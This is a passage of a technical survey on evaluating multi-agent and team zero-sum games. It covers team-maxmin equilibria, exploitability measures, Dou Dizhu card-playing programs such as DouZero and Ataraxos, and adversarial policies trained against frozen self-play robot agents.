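Farina's table labels the team-maxmin case "no communication ever", but Basilico and colleagues let the teammates choose their strategies together as long as they draw their actions separately. The second reading is more useful for reinforcement learning, where teammates often train together and then act alone. The last two rows of the table give the same number only because nobody in the bit game learns anything during play. Private messages would help a lot in card games such as bridge, or Dou Dizhu, where two peasants with hidden hands play against a landlord.

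An evaluator should give the test opponents the same means of coordination that the agent's real opponents will have. If the real opponents are separate programs that have never interacted, the evaluator should assume they play independently. If one operator runs them all, they can easily share a secret seed, so the evaluator should allow it.

A team gains nothing from shared randomness against a fixed lone player, because some single joint plan does at least as well as any mixture of plans. The attackers therefore have to train together, but they don't need a secret shared seed. They do need one when the team is fixed and the lone player retrains against it. In the bit game, two networks that trained together but sample their actions from separate seeds can't guarantee more than 1/4, however long they trained. A team that relies on a shared seed drops from 1/2 to 1/4 if the evaluator's code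 gives each member its own seed, and to 0 if the attacker can read the shared one.

Bigger teams can lose much more without a shared draw. For games with *n* players in total, *m* actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, Basilico and colleagues prove that a shared draw multiplies the team's guarantee by at most *m*^(*n*−2). Some games reach this limit, including the bit game, where the factor is 2. If five teammates all had to match, independent coins would guarantee 1/32 and a shared coin 1/2, a factor of 16. Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, measure the same loss as a difference. They also show that the obvious fix, in which each teammate keeps its own action frequencies from the shared plan but draws separately, has no general guarantee.

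### Team exploitability in physical deception

The lesson of the bit game is that opponents on the same team should change together, and Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, define exploitability that way. For a team *Z*, which may have only one member, it is

$$\text{Exploitability}(Z)=\max_{\sigma}\,U(\pi_Z,\sigma)-U(\pi_Z,\rho)$$

where *U* is the performance of the side facing *Z*, ρ stands for that side's current policies, and σ for any policies its members could switch to together. In practice, they froze *Z* and trained new neural networks against it with MADDPG until convergence, which gives an estimate of the maximum.

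The formula subtracts the score of the current opponents instead of the value of the game, so weak current opponents raise the result. In the bit game, a lone player who flips a fair coin has an exploitability of 1/4 if its current opponents flip coins and 0 if they play (0,0), even though its policy is the same in both cases and no other policy would be safer.

Milani and colleagues tested decision trees, which people can read more easily than neural networks. They trained policies with MADDPG and then fitted small trees to imitate them. IVIPER fits each agent's tree separately, while MAVIPER grows a team's trees together and tries to predict what the teammates' finished trees will do. In physical deception, with two defenders and one adversary, the MAVIPER defenders were the least exploitable at all three tree depths tested (2, 4 and 6). For the adversary, plain imitation of the MADDPG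 policy was the least exploitable, with MAVIPER and IVIPER about level behind it. That similarity fits the design, because the two methods are the same for an agent with no teammates.

Only the adversary's result depends on joint deviation, since testing the defenders means retraining a single opponent. The defenders' result is also harder to interpret because both sides can succeed in the same episode, as in Lowe and colleagues' experiment. The defenders succeed if they cover both targets at once, and the adversary succeeds if it reaches the true one. In a separate test against a MADDPG adversary, MAVIPER's defenders covered both targets in 76% of episodes, while defenders trained with fitted Q-iteration, an older tree method, did so in almost none. Yet the adversary reached the true target more often against MAVIPER's defenders (71%) than against those trained with fitted Q-iteration (58%).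 An exploitability score based only on the adversary's success would leave out most of the difference between these two teams.

### Larger teams and restricted deviations

Allowing every joint deviation quickly becomes impractical as teams grow. In MAgent Battle, a grid game with 21 actions per player, three teammates have 9,261 joint actions at each step and sixteen have about 10²¹. *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise called the restricted correlated-team maxmin equilibrium. Each player has a set of policies it can switch to alone and a set of joint changes it can make with teammates, and the equilibrium holds if no change in either set raises the team's reward. This is a Nash equilibrium when the second set is empty and the full correlated equilibrium when it contains every joint change.

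Their algorithm, S-PSRO, builds a population of team policies by repeatedly adding an approximate best response to a mixture of the existing ones. Within each response, the teammates update one after another, and each takes account of the updates before it. They compared S-PSRO with Team-PSRO, whose teammates share one network, and with PSRO using a single joint policy for the team. They then trained several kinds of attacking team against each resulting policy. In every case, the teams that updated in sequence were the strongest attackers. The table gives their results, averaged over three seeds (lower is better for the policy under attack).

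| Team sizes | S-PSRO | Team-PSRO | PSRO with a joint policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 9.5 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| 6 against 6 | 20.2 | 23.9 | 13.4 |
| 12 against 12 | 13.0 | 28.2 | 16.2 |
| 16 against 16 | 13.4 | 25.4 | 26.9 |

S-PSRO is the worst of the three in the smallest game and the best in the two largest, so the restriction helps only when the full set of joint policies is too big to search.

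The choice of attacker matters as much as the choice of algorithm. An attacking team with a joint policy can in principle do anything a sequential team can, but in the experiment it did worse in all twelve comparisons. Against S-PSRO with sixteen players a side, the joint attackers scored −1.7 and the sequential ones 13.4. True exploitability is never negative, so the joint attackers had failed to learn. An evaluator who used only joint attackers, the strongest kind in theory, would have missed S-PSRO's weakness, which is a good reason to train several kinds and report the highest score.

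Liu and colleagues also tested S-PSRO in Google Research Football, a simulated five-a-side match in which the game's own program controls each goalkeeper. S-PSRO had a higher Elo rating (computed from match results) and a better goal difference than Team-PSRO and a version with independent learners. The paper's abstract lists football among the games where S-PSRO is less exploitable, but the football experiments did not train attackers against the finished teams. They measured match results and playing statistics, which are evidence that S-PSRO plays better against those rivals but not that it is harder to exploit.

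### Computing an equilibrium

An adversarial team Markov game extends the bit game to many states and steps. Teammates with identical rewards face one opponent whose reward is the negative of their total. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) gave the first algorithm that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium of such a game in polynomial time. In each round, every teammate separately makes a small improvement to its policy, and then the opponent switches to a best response. After the last round, the algorithm computes an opponent policy that completes the equilibrium. The running time depends on the sum of the players' action counts instead of their product, which for ten teammates with five actions each means 50 instead of nearly ten million.

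The algorithm needs the complete rules of the game, including all transition probabilities. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) removed that requirement with a method that learns from sampled play, in which each player sees the state and its own reward. The players still have to take turns updating.

These results depend on the equilibrium being approximate. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding an equilibrium to very high precision is CLS-complete even with two teammates against one opponent. CLS is a class of search problems that always have a solution but have no known polynomial-time method. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) shows that with two players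 on each side, finding an equilibrium to even moderate precision is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with arbitrary payoffs.

The difficulty comes from the opponents acting as a team, not just from their number. *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) extended the fast approximation to one-step games with several independent opponents, such as rangers facing separate poachers. Each opponent's payoff depends on its own action and the team's actions, but not on the other opponents' actions.

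All these fast methods look for a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The team-maxmin equilibrium remains hard to compute. In the bit game, "everyone always picks 0" is an exact Nash equilibrium, but the team scores 0, when it could guarantee itself 1/4 if each teammate chose a bit by an independent coin flip. This equilibrium would still pass the stopping test that Maddila and colleagues use, which checks the largest gain available to any single player.

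## Dou Dizhu, one landlord against two peasants

Dou Dizhu ("fighting the landlord") is the most popular card game in China. Like the bit game, it sets two teammates (the peasants) against a lone player (the landlord), but players' cards are hidden and there are far too many positions to solve by hand. The pack has 54 cards, including two jokers. Each player gets 17, and the landlord also takes the remaining three and plays first. The next player must either beat the last play with a higher one of the same kind (a single card, a pair, a run of five or more, and so on) or pass. After two passes in a row, whoever made the last play can lead with any kind of play. Four of a kind, called a bomb, beats every ordinary play, and the two jokers together beat any bomb.

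The landlord wins by running out of cards first. The peasants win together as soon as either runs out, so a peasant with hopeless cards can still win by helping the other. The peasants can't see each other's hands and can communicate only through the cards they play.

### Playing every deal twice

*DouZero* (Zha, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes a program of the same name, trained by self-play with a separate network for each of the three seats. Each network predicts the final result of every legal move, and the program plays the move with the best predicted result. Its main rival was DeltaDou, an older program that searches through possible continuations before each move and had reached the level of top human players.

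Computing exploitability is infeasible in a game this large, so Zha and colleagues ran head-to-head matches. Program A plays a deal as the landlord against two peasants that use program B. Then the programs swap sides and replay the same deal.

Swapping sides removes the advantage of the role, since both programs play landlord equally often. Replaying the same cards removes much of the luck, because each program gets one win from a hand that any landlord would win with. Such deals also pull the overall result towards 50%, so a small lead can reflect a large difference in skill. If the cards alone decided half of all deals, a program that won 67% of the games on the other half would score only 58.5% overall.

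Botzone, an online platform where DouZero ranked first among 344 programs in October 2020, has programs swap roles for a second game. But according to Zha and colleagues, it dealt new cards for that game, so one program could get bad hands twice.

### Winning games and winning points

Zha and colleagues report winning percentage, the share of games a program wins across both roles, and average difference in points, its average net gain per game. A game is worth 1 point, and every bomb doubles that. A program that wins six games without bombs and loses four with one bomb each wins 60% of its games but averages −0.2 points per game, because it gains 6 points and loses 8.

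This disagreement also occurs in practice. Zha and colleagues trained one version of DouZero to win games and another to win points, then played them against each other. The points version won only 43.8% of the games but finished ahead by an average of 0.07 points a game. The version trained to win games plays bombs freely, even when it is losing, because a doubled loss counts the same as any other loss in its reward.

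In the main results, DouZero beats DeltaDou with a winning percentage of 58.6% and an average gain of 0.258 points. These are the results of two different versions, and neither version achieved both:

| DouZero version | Games won against DeltaDou | Points gained per game |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to win games | 58.6% | 0.152 |
| Trained to win points | 52.5% | 0.258 |

DeltaDou was trained to score points. When DouZero is trained for the same goal, its lead over DeltaDou in games won shrinks from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, so most of the larger lead may reflect the programs' different goals rather than a difference in skill.

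### How much each role contributes

The version trained to win games won 48.7% of its games as the landlord against DeltaDou and 68.4% as the peasants. It looks much stronger as the peasants, but on random deals the peasants have the easier job. The landlord's win rates in all four pairings show this:

| Landlord | Against DouZero peasants | Against DeltaDou peasants |
|---|---|---|
| DouZero | 41.59% | 48.70% |
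| DeltaDou | 31.66% | 41.20% |

When DouZero or DeltaDou plays itself, the peasants win over 58% of games. To separate skill from role, an evaluator can change one side at a time, as with the predators and prey. Replacing DeltaDou's landlord with DouZero's raises the landlord's win rate by 7.5 points against DeltaDou's peasants and 9.9 against DouZero's, an average of 8.7. Replacing DeltaDou's peasants with DouZero's lowers the landlord's win rate by 9.5 points for DeltaDou's landlord and 7.1 for DouZero's, an average of 8.3. DouZero is therefore better than DeltaDou by about the same amount in both roles. With 10,000 deals, each win rate has a standard error of about half a point, so the difference between 8.7 and 8.3 is within sampling error.

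The interaction is 2.4 points, which is small compared with the two role effects, unlike in the first pursuit game. The role effects average 8.5 points, which matches DouZero's margin above 50% in the overall match, apart from rounding. For the version trained to win points, the role effects are only 3.3 points for the landlord and 1.7 for the peasants.

Zha and colleagues remark that DouZero's advantage tends to be larger as the peasants, and suggest that its peasants may have learned to cooperate. To check the first claim, it is enough to compare how each program does against itself. After averaging as above, program A's advantage over program B is larger as the peasants exactly when A's peasants do better against A's landlord than B's peasants do against B's landlord, because the other terms cancel.

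DouZero's peasants win 58.4% of games against its own landlord. For CQN, an earlier learning program, peasants win 47.6% against CQN's own landlord, so DouZero's advantage over CQN is 10.8 points larger as the peasants than as the landlord. DouZero's advantage over three programs with hand-written rules is also larger as the peasants. The two strongest rivals are DeltaDou, whose peasants win 58.8% against its own landlord, and a network that Zha and colleagues trained to imitate expert human players, whose peasants win 59.3% against its own landlord. DouZero's advantage over these two is larger as the landlord, but by less than one point in each case.

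### What bidding changes

Those matches used random deals, but in the full game players look at their 17 cards and then bid up to 3 points. The highest bidder becomes the landlord and therefore tends to have a good hand. The bid also multiplies the stakes. Lei and Lei (2024), in *AlphaDou*, trained a program for the full game, with three networks for bidding and three for playing the cards.

Lei and Lei tested AlphaDou and DouZero ResNet as landlords against DouZero's peasants. AlphaDou uses the bids when it plays, while DouZero ResNet, an improved version of DouZero, does not.

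| Landlord | Win rate with random roles | Win rate with bidding |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDou | 51.4% | 78.5% |
| DouZero ResNet | 49.0% | 77.1% |

DouZero ResNet plays its cards the same way in both columns, so its 28-point rise in win rate comes from better hands. AlphaDou's win rate rises by 27 points, which gives no sign that knowing the bids helped it as the landlord.

Across both roles, AlphaDou beat DouZero in 59.7% of games without bidding and 61.7% with it. Combined with the landlord results, these figures imply that AlphaDou's win rate as the peasants fell from about 68% without bidding to 45% with it. AlphaDou therefore looks much stronger as the peasants without bidding and as the landlord with it, though its overall lead hardly changes. Lei and Lei see the two-point overall rise as evidence that AlphaDou adapts its play to the bids. But DouZero ResNet's overall win rate against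 DouZero also rose by 1.1 points, and a few thousand games are too few to distinguish the two gains.

Points are even less comparable across tests. In the matches with bidding, AlphaDou gained 0.576 points a game against DouZero under the simple scoring rule, but 1.585 when the score for the same games included the bids and a bonus for shutting out the other side.

To test the bidding alone, Lei and Lei had DouZero play all the cards and changed only the bidding network, one seat at a time. Switching from a simpler bidding network to AlphaDou's raised the first bidder's average from −0.119 to 0.014 points a game, the second's from 0.184 to 0.266 and the third's from −0.065 to 0.108. With AlphaDou's network in all three seats, the averages were −0.035, 0.127 and −0.090, because the scores sum to zero and the three players can't all gain at once. Lei and Lei give no error bars, and gains this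 small could be partly luck in a game with such variable stakes.

Zha and colleagues also ran a test with bidding, in which three programs sat at the same table and played each deal six times, once for every seating order. DouZero won 58.0% of games, DeltaDou 46.1% and the imitation network 38.1%. These add up to 142.2% because both peasants win when the landlord loses. The peasants must therefore have won 42.2% of games and the landlord 57.8%. An equal share in this test is 47.4% rather than 50%.

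### Whether the peasants cooperate

Zha and colleagues looked for cooperation in individual games. In one, a peasant chooses a card to play when its teammate has only one left. DouZero's three highest-rated moves are all low single cards, which give the teammate a chance to finish. It also rates a 3 well above a 4 (0.971 against 0.808), perhaps because the teammate's last card could be a 4, which would not beat another 4. In another game, a peasant that could win by itself passes and lets its teammate win. Zha and colleagues conclude that the peasants "may have learned to cooperate". Selected examples can't support much more than that, because they don't show how often the peasants miss such chances or how many games they win by cooperating.

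In an experiment that bears more directly on the question, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022, *DouZero+*) trained a version of DouZero in which every player could see the next player's hand. This version played better in both roles, especially as the peasants. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to better cooperation and to choosing cards that the landlord can't beat.

The experiment can't separate those two explanations. Play passes from the landlord to the first peasant and then to the second, so the first peasant saw its teammate's hand and the second saw the landlord's. A cleaner test of how much the peasants lose by not knowing each other's cards would show the first peasant's network its teammate's hand and change nothing else.

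It is also unclear whether the peasants can cooperate with partners they did not train with. Two networks that learn together can develop private conventions, such as leading a low pair to signal that the rest of the hand is strong. When one program plays both peasants in a match, it benefits from such conventions even if no other partner would understand them.

Cross-play could measure this. DouZero has a separate network for each seat, so an evaluator could train it ten times and pair the first peasant from one run with the second peasant from another. That gives 10 original pairs and 90 mixed ones. Every pair would play the same deals against the same landlords, preferably from additional runs so that no pair faces a landlord it trained with. If the mixed pairs won less often, the difference would show how much the peasants depend on a familiar partner.

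That loss can be severe in other card games. In Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that scores fell sharply when agents played with unfamiliar partners, in some cases almost to zero. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) used cross-play between Hanabi agents as an easier substitute for testing them with people, and introduced a training method that raised their cross-play scores. The loss may be much smaller for peasants, who mostly need to get rid of their cards, than in Hanabi, which depends on hints.

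Nobody appears to have published this test for Dou Dizhu. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) observes that research on unfamiliar teammates has rarely included an opponent. The closest test is the three-program one with bidding, where the two peasants always came from different programs. DouZero still won the most games, so it doesn't need its own partner to do well. But Zha and colleagues did not run the same deals with matching peasants, so it is unknown how much the unfamiliar partner hurt DouZero's results.

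### Ataraxos

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) developed Ataraxos for the board game Stratego, then applied the same method to Dou Dizhu. A policy network learns by self-play, and a second network learns to predict who holds the unseen cards. Before each decision, Ataraxos samples possible hands, plays out its options with the policy network, and shifts its policy towards the options that did best.

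Ataraxos played 10,000 duplicate deals against DouZero and another 10,000 against PerfectDou, the strongest earlier program. Averaged over both roles, it beat PerfectDou by 0.199 points per game (standard error 0.015) and DouZero by 0.350 (standard error 0.016). It also beat its own policy network, which played without search, by 0.107 points per game.

One program controlled both peasants, but as two independent players, each seeing only its own hand and the public play. In the terms of the bit game, they could agree on strategies beforehand but couldn't exchange private messages. Each still benefited from having a familiar partner. When Ataraxos plays out its options, it uses its own policy network to simulate the other peasant. The simulation is nearly accurate in these matches but might be badly wrong with a stranger.

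The table gives the peasants' average points per game. The standard errors are about 0.035 where Ataraxos takes part and 0.011 elsewhere.

| Peasants | Ataraxos landlord | Policy network landlord | PerfectDou landlord | DouZero landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos | 0.696 | 0.827 | 0.855 | 1.003 |
| Policy network | 0.612 | 0.707 | 0.811 | 0.877 |
| PerfectDou | 0.456 | 0.507 | 0.601 | 0.656 |
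| DouZero | 0.301 | 0.304 | 0.373 | 0.453 |

Against PerfectDou, Ataraxos gains 0.855 points as the peasants and loses 0.456 as the landlord, for an average lead of 0.199. Changing one side at a time, as before, shows that its landlord scores about 0.15 points more than PerfectDou's and its peasants about 0.25 more. The difference between these two advantages is 0.095, with a standard error of about 0.037, so Ataraxos probably has a larger advantage as the peasants.

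Sokota and colleagues also conclude from these results that search helps the peasants in particular, perhaps by improving their coordination. The evidence is mixed. In the four pairings of Ataraxos and its policy network, search adds about 0.10 points for the peasants and 0.11 for the landlord. Against PerfectDou, it adds 0.04 as the peasants and 0.05 as the landlord. Only the results against DouZero support the claim, since there search adds 0.13 as the peasants and almost nothing as the landlord.

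Because Ataraxos and PerfectDou played each role on duplicate deals, the standard error of the overall lead was 0.015 instead of about 0.025. Matching that precision with different deals for each role would take nearly three times as many games. None of these standard errors includes the variation between training runs.

The policy network's results are not independent of those in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026). Fan and Farina report that their program, VRPO, gained 0.152 points against PerfectDou and 0.286 against DouZero over 100,000 duplicate deals. Sokota and colleagues give identical figures and standard errors for their policy network and say they took them from earlier evaluations. The two papers also share two authors, so this is probably one result reported twice.

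Fan and Farina's measure of exploitability counts only what each player could gain by changing policy alone, so it misses what the two peasants could gain only by changing together, the weakness seen in the bit game. They calculated it only for smaller games and used matches to evaluate play in Dou Dizhu. None of these evaluations involved training a new landlord against a fixed pair of peasants, so it is unknown how much such a landlord could win from Ataraxos's peasants.

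## Robot contests against a purpose-trained attacker

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, took the step missing from the Dou Dizhu evaluations: they trained new opponents against policies that no longer changed. Their victims were simulated robots that another team, Bansal and colleagues, had trained by self-play and released in 2018. Each robot senses its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues used four two-player games:

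- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it.
- Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalie.
- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a robot wins by staying on its feet until the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants has the same rules, but the robots have four legs.

### How the attack works

The first step is to freeze the victim's network for the whole attack. Gleave and colleagues argue that this is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop training it.

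The second step is to make the victim part of the environment. Whenever the attacker chooses an action, the program draws an action from the victim's policy, and the simulator works out the next state from both. From the attacker's side, the probability of reaching state *s*′ is

$$T_\alpha(s'\mid s,a_\alpha)=\sum_{a_v}\pi_v(a_v\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_v)$$

where *T* is the game's own transition rule, π_v the victim's policy, and *a*_α and *a*_v the two robots' actions. Nothing on the right-hand side changes while the attacker learns.

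The last step is to train the attacker with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard single-agent algorithm. The attacker gets a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. It can play against the victim but never has access to the victim's weights. Researchers later used the same approach against Go programs and against cooperative teams, where the attacker took the place of one team member.

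The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many as any victim, in about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers against each victim, each from a different random seed, and played 1,000 games for each final result.

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker won 86% of games as the blocker, compared with 47% for the normal opponent, a blocker from the victim's own self-play training. The attacker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

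The blocker's side gained 39 percentage points when only its policy changed, so the original pair was far from a Nash equilibrium. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the pair's NashConv is at least 0.39. The runner's exploitability is harder to state because nobody knows the value of the game, which is how often a perfect blocker would stop a perfect runner. Gleave and colleagues avoid this problem by defining "exploitability" as the victim's performance against its worst-case opponent, without subtracting the game's value.

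### What the controls rule out

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner falls over whenever its opponent does something unfamiliar. They matched the victims with an opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. Both opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in the sumo games, so unfamiliar behavior alone does not beat these victims.

The same control is less reassuring in Kick and Defend, where the random and motionless opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games. A goalie wins whenever the kicker fails to score, even if it did nothing to cause the miss. According to the slides for Gleave and colleagues' talk on *Adversarial Policies*, the attacker won 93% of games there and the normal goalie won 80%. Both figures probably include some of these unearned wins.

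Measurements inside the victims' networks support the same conclusion. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a victim network's activity during normal games, then checked how probable its activity was against other opponents. The activity was least probable against the attacker. It was only slightly more probable against the random opponent, which hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend, so unusual activity is not enough to make a victim lose.

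Another possibility is that the attacker wins simply by getting in the runner's way. Gleave and colleagues tested this with a "masked" runner, which has the same network but always receives a typical starting position instead of the blocker's actual position. The table gives the blocker's win rate.

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |
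| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |

The attack works through what the runner sees. The masked runner won 99% of its games against the attacker, whereas an obstacle would stop a blind runner at least as well as a sighted one. Masking did not make the runner better in general, for instance by removing a distracting input, because the masked runner lost far more often to the normal blocker (bottom row). Masking is therefore useful as a defence only if the runner will never meet any opponent other than this attacker.

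Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, ran the reverse control by blinding the blockers. The normal blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, but an attacker trained with the 2019 method fell only from 56% to 48%. Most of that attacker's success evidently doesn't depend on reacting to the runner.

Gleave and colleagues point out that these results are non-transitive. The masked runner beats the attacker, the attacker beats the normal runner, the normal runner beats the normal blocker, and the normal blocker beats the masked runner. The evidence for one link in this cycle is weak, since the normal runner won only 52% or 53% of its games against the normal blocker, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. And 50% isn't a natural dividing line when the two sides have different tasks. But the table supports the point even without the cycle. Compared with the normal blocker,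 the attacker does much better against the normal runner and much worse against the masked runner, so no single ranking of the two blockers can be right.

### Where the attack was weak

A robot that falls in Sumo Humans loses, so the attackers learned to kneel in the centre of the arena instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the kneeling robot. Against the other two victims, the attackers won 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. The attack did badly in Sumo Ants.

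Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the attacker controls more of the victim's inputs. A humanoid opponent's joint positions make up 24 of those inputs, while an ant's make up only 15. Comparing the two can't isolate this cause, because their bodies differ in many other ways. For example, a four-legged robot is presumably harder to topple. The attackers' training settings may also have affected the results, since Gleave and colleagues tuned some of them on Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans but not on Sumo Ants.

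Later attacks show that an attacker's weak result proves little about the victim's robustness. Bui and colleagues trained a second network to predict the victim's next action and gave the prediction to the attacker as an extra input. They compared two versions of this attack with the 2019 method and with a method by Guo and colleagues, which rewards the attacker for its own return minus the victim's. The table gives win rates over 1,000 games, using the better of Bui and colleagues' two versions for each type of contest.

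| Game | Normal opponent | 2019 method | Guo and colleagues' method | Bui and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 73% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

The Sumo Humans victim lost 22% of its games to the 2019 attack and 73% to the newest one. An evaluator who used only the 2019 method might have called the victim fairly robust, and a better attack than the newest might beat it even more often. An attacker's low win rate can result from the wrong algorithm, too little training or an unlucky seed as easily as from a robust victim.

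The results for Sumo Ants depend on how the evaluator counts ties. The normal opponent won or tied 56% of games, compared with 41% for attackers trained with the 2019 method and about 80% for those trained with the two later methods. By that measure, the later attacks succeeded. But if a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, the normal opponent averages −0.05 a game, the 2019 attackers −0.49 and the later attackers about −0.17. The normal opponent's score is the highest of these, which makes it the best available lower bound on what a best response would earn. Evaluators should therefore include normal opponents among the candidates when they look for the worst case.

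Ties may also explain part of the difference between the two papers. Under Bansal and colleagues' original sumo rules, a game is a tie if a robot falls before its opponent has touched it. Gleave and colleagues changed the rule so that the other robot wins, which favours an attacker that works without contact. Bui and colleagues write that a victim can easily get a tie by jumping to the ground untouched, which suggests that they kept the original rule. When they reran the 2019 attack in Sumo Humans, it won only 22% of games but won or tied 61%, close to the 63% of wins that Gleave and colleagues reported in their talk.

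Ties can't explain the different results in You Shall Not Pass, which has none. The 2019 method won 86% of games in the original paper and 56% in the rerun. The normal blocker's win rate also fell, from 47% to 38%, although both teams used the same released policies. A gap of nine points over 1,000 games is about four standard errors, so the two test set-ups probably differed in some way that isn't clear from either paper.

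### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to train the victim further against the attacker that beat it. When Gleave and colleagues did this in You Shall Not Pass, the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the retrained runner could no longer play well against the normal blocker. They also retrained a second runner against either the attacker or the normal blocker, chosen at random for each game. This runner resisted the attacker about as well and kept more of its skill against the normal blocker, though the normal blocker beat it in 57% of games, up from 48% against the original runner.

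They then ran the attack again from the start. New attackers beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first attacker had beaten the original. According to the slides from Gleave and colleagues' talk, the old attacker won 11% of games against one retrained runner, and a new attacker won 88%. An evaluator who tested the defence only with the old attacker would have reported an improvement of about 75 percentage points, which disappears once the attacker retrains.

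The retraining did change how the attack worked. The new attackers tripped the runner by lying in its path, whereas the first attacker had made it fall without contact, a difference that the win rate alone does not show. Gleave and colleagues take this change as a sign that retraining protects a victim against attacks that rely on confusing it, and they hope that repeating the retraining against many attackers will help.

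Bui and colleagues had more success at avoiding forgetting. They retrained the runner against a mixture of their own attacker and the normal blocker. The runner's win rate rose from 33% to 88% against that attacker and from 62% to 72% against the normal blocker. In Sumo Ants, the same kind of retraining lowered the victim's win rate against its normal opponent from 44% to 33%. They conclude that retraining makes victims more resilient to "any adversarial policies", but the attackers in these tests had all finished training before the victims were retrained. Supporting that claim would require training new attackers against the retrained victims.

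### The best attacker of five

The 86% in You Shall Not Pass is the result for the best of five attackers. Whether to report the best result depends on the claim being made.

The highest win rate among the attackers is the right measure of how badly this runner can lose, because each attacker's true win rate is a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could achieve. Suppose five attackers win 86%, 80%, 75%, 20% and 5% of games. Their average is 53%, but a real adversary would use the first one, and the two that failed to learn don't make the runner any safer.

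The best attacker's win rate is the wrong measure of how well the attack works in a typical run, because it tends to rise with the number of attempts. If attackers' true win rates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of five will be about 12 points above the mean on average, and the best of twenty about 19. For the same reason, comparing the best of five attackers with a single normal blocker favors the attacker. Gleave and colleagues also plotted the median, lowest and highest of the five runs during training. The median attacker also had a higher win rate than the normal blocker, so their conclusion doesn't depend on choosing the best run.

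Picking the attacker with the highest score also favors attackers that got lucky in the test games. If all five attackers had a true win rate of 86%, the best of their five scores over 1,000 games each would average about 87.3%. With 100 games each, it would average about 90%. To remove this bias, the evaluator can pick the best attacker on one set of games and report its score on a new set.

Neither more attackers nor more games can make up for a shortage of victims. Bansal and colleagues had released only one trained runner for You Shall Not Pass, so all the results for that game concern a single training run. One victim is enough to prove that self-play can produce a policy with a serious hidden weakness, which is what Gleave and colleagues set out to show. It can't tell us how often self-play does so. For that, an evaluator would train *V* victims, attack each one *K* times, and calculate

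$$\frac1V\sum_{v=1}^{V}\max_{k\le K} w_{vk}$$

where *w* is the win rate of attacker *k* against victim *v*. The maximum is over attackers because the question for each victim is its worst case, and the average is over victims because the claim is about the method that trained them.

### Attackers as a routine measurement

Many researchers now train attackers, often called "exploiters", to compare learning algorithms. In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used them to test an algorithm that keeps each player's policy close to a reference policy and periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. They compared it with four other algorithms on seven two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Four of the games, including Leduc poker, are small enough to compute exploitability exactly. They trained attackers for the other three: Liar's Dice, Battleship and two-player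 no-limit Texas hold'em.

Each attacker trained from scratch with PPO for 10,000 updates against a fixed policy that had itself trained for up to 250,000. Within each game, the attackers used the same network architecture as the policies, and every algorithm faced the same attack budget. Yu and colleagues averaged the attacker's gain over the two seats, which amounts to NashConv divided by two, and presented the result as a lower bound. They reported the mean and standard deviation over five training runs of each algorithm.

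In the small games, NashPG had low exploitability and did as well as its rivals or better. In the large games, Yu and colleagues added direct matches of 1,024 games to check the exploitability estimates. NashPG had a positive average payoff against every rival in every game, although two of its twelve leads, both over an algorithm called MMD, were within one standard deviation of zero. The matches ranked the algorithms in broadly the same order as the attackers did, which Yu and colleagues count as some evidence, though indirect, that the estimates are informative. Running the same attackers on the four small games, where the true exploitability is known, would show how much of the available gain they find.

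Ding recommends using one attacker for all the policies in a comparison, with the same algorithm and settings. Otherwise, a policy could look more robust just because its attacker was worse. But Timbers and colleagues' poker experiments showed that identical settings don't guarantee equally good attacks. It is safer to run the same set of varied attackers against every policy and keep the highest attacker score for each.

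*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a paper on games with up to thousands of agents, follows this approach. The researchers gave one seat to an attacker and filled the others with copies of the policy under test. They trained three attackers, each with a different method and 50,000 practice games, and used the best attacker's score for what they call a lower bound on exploitability. Like NashConv in the bit game, this test misses gains that require several agents to change their policies together.

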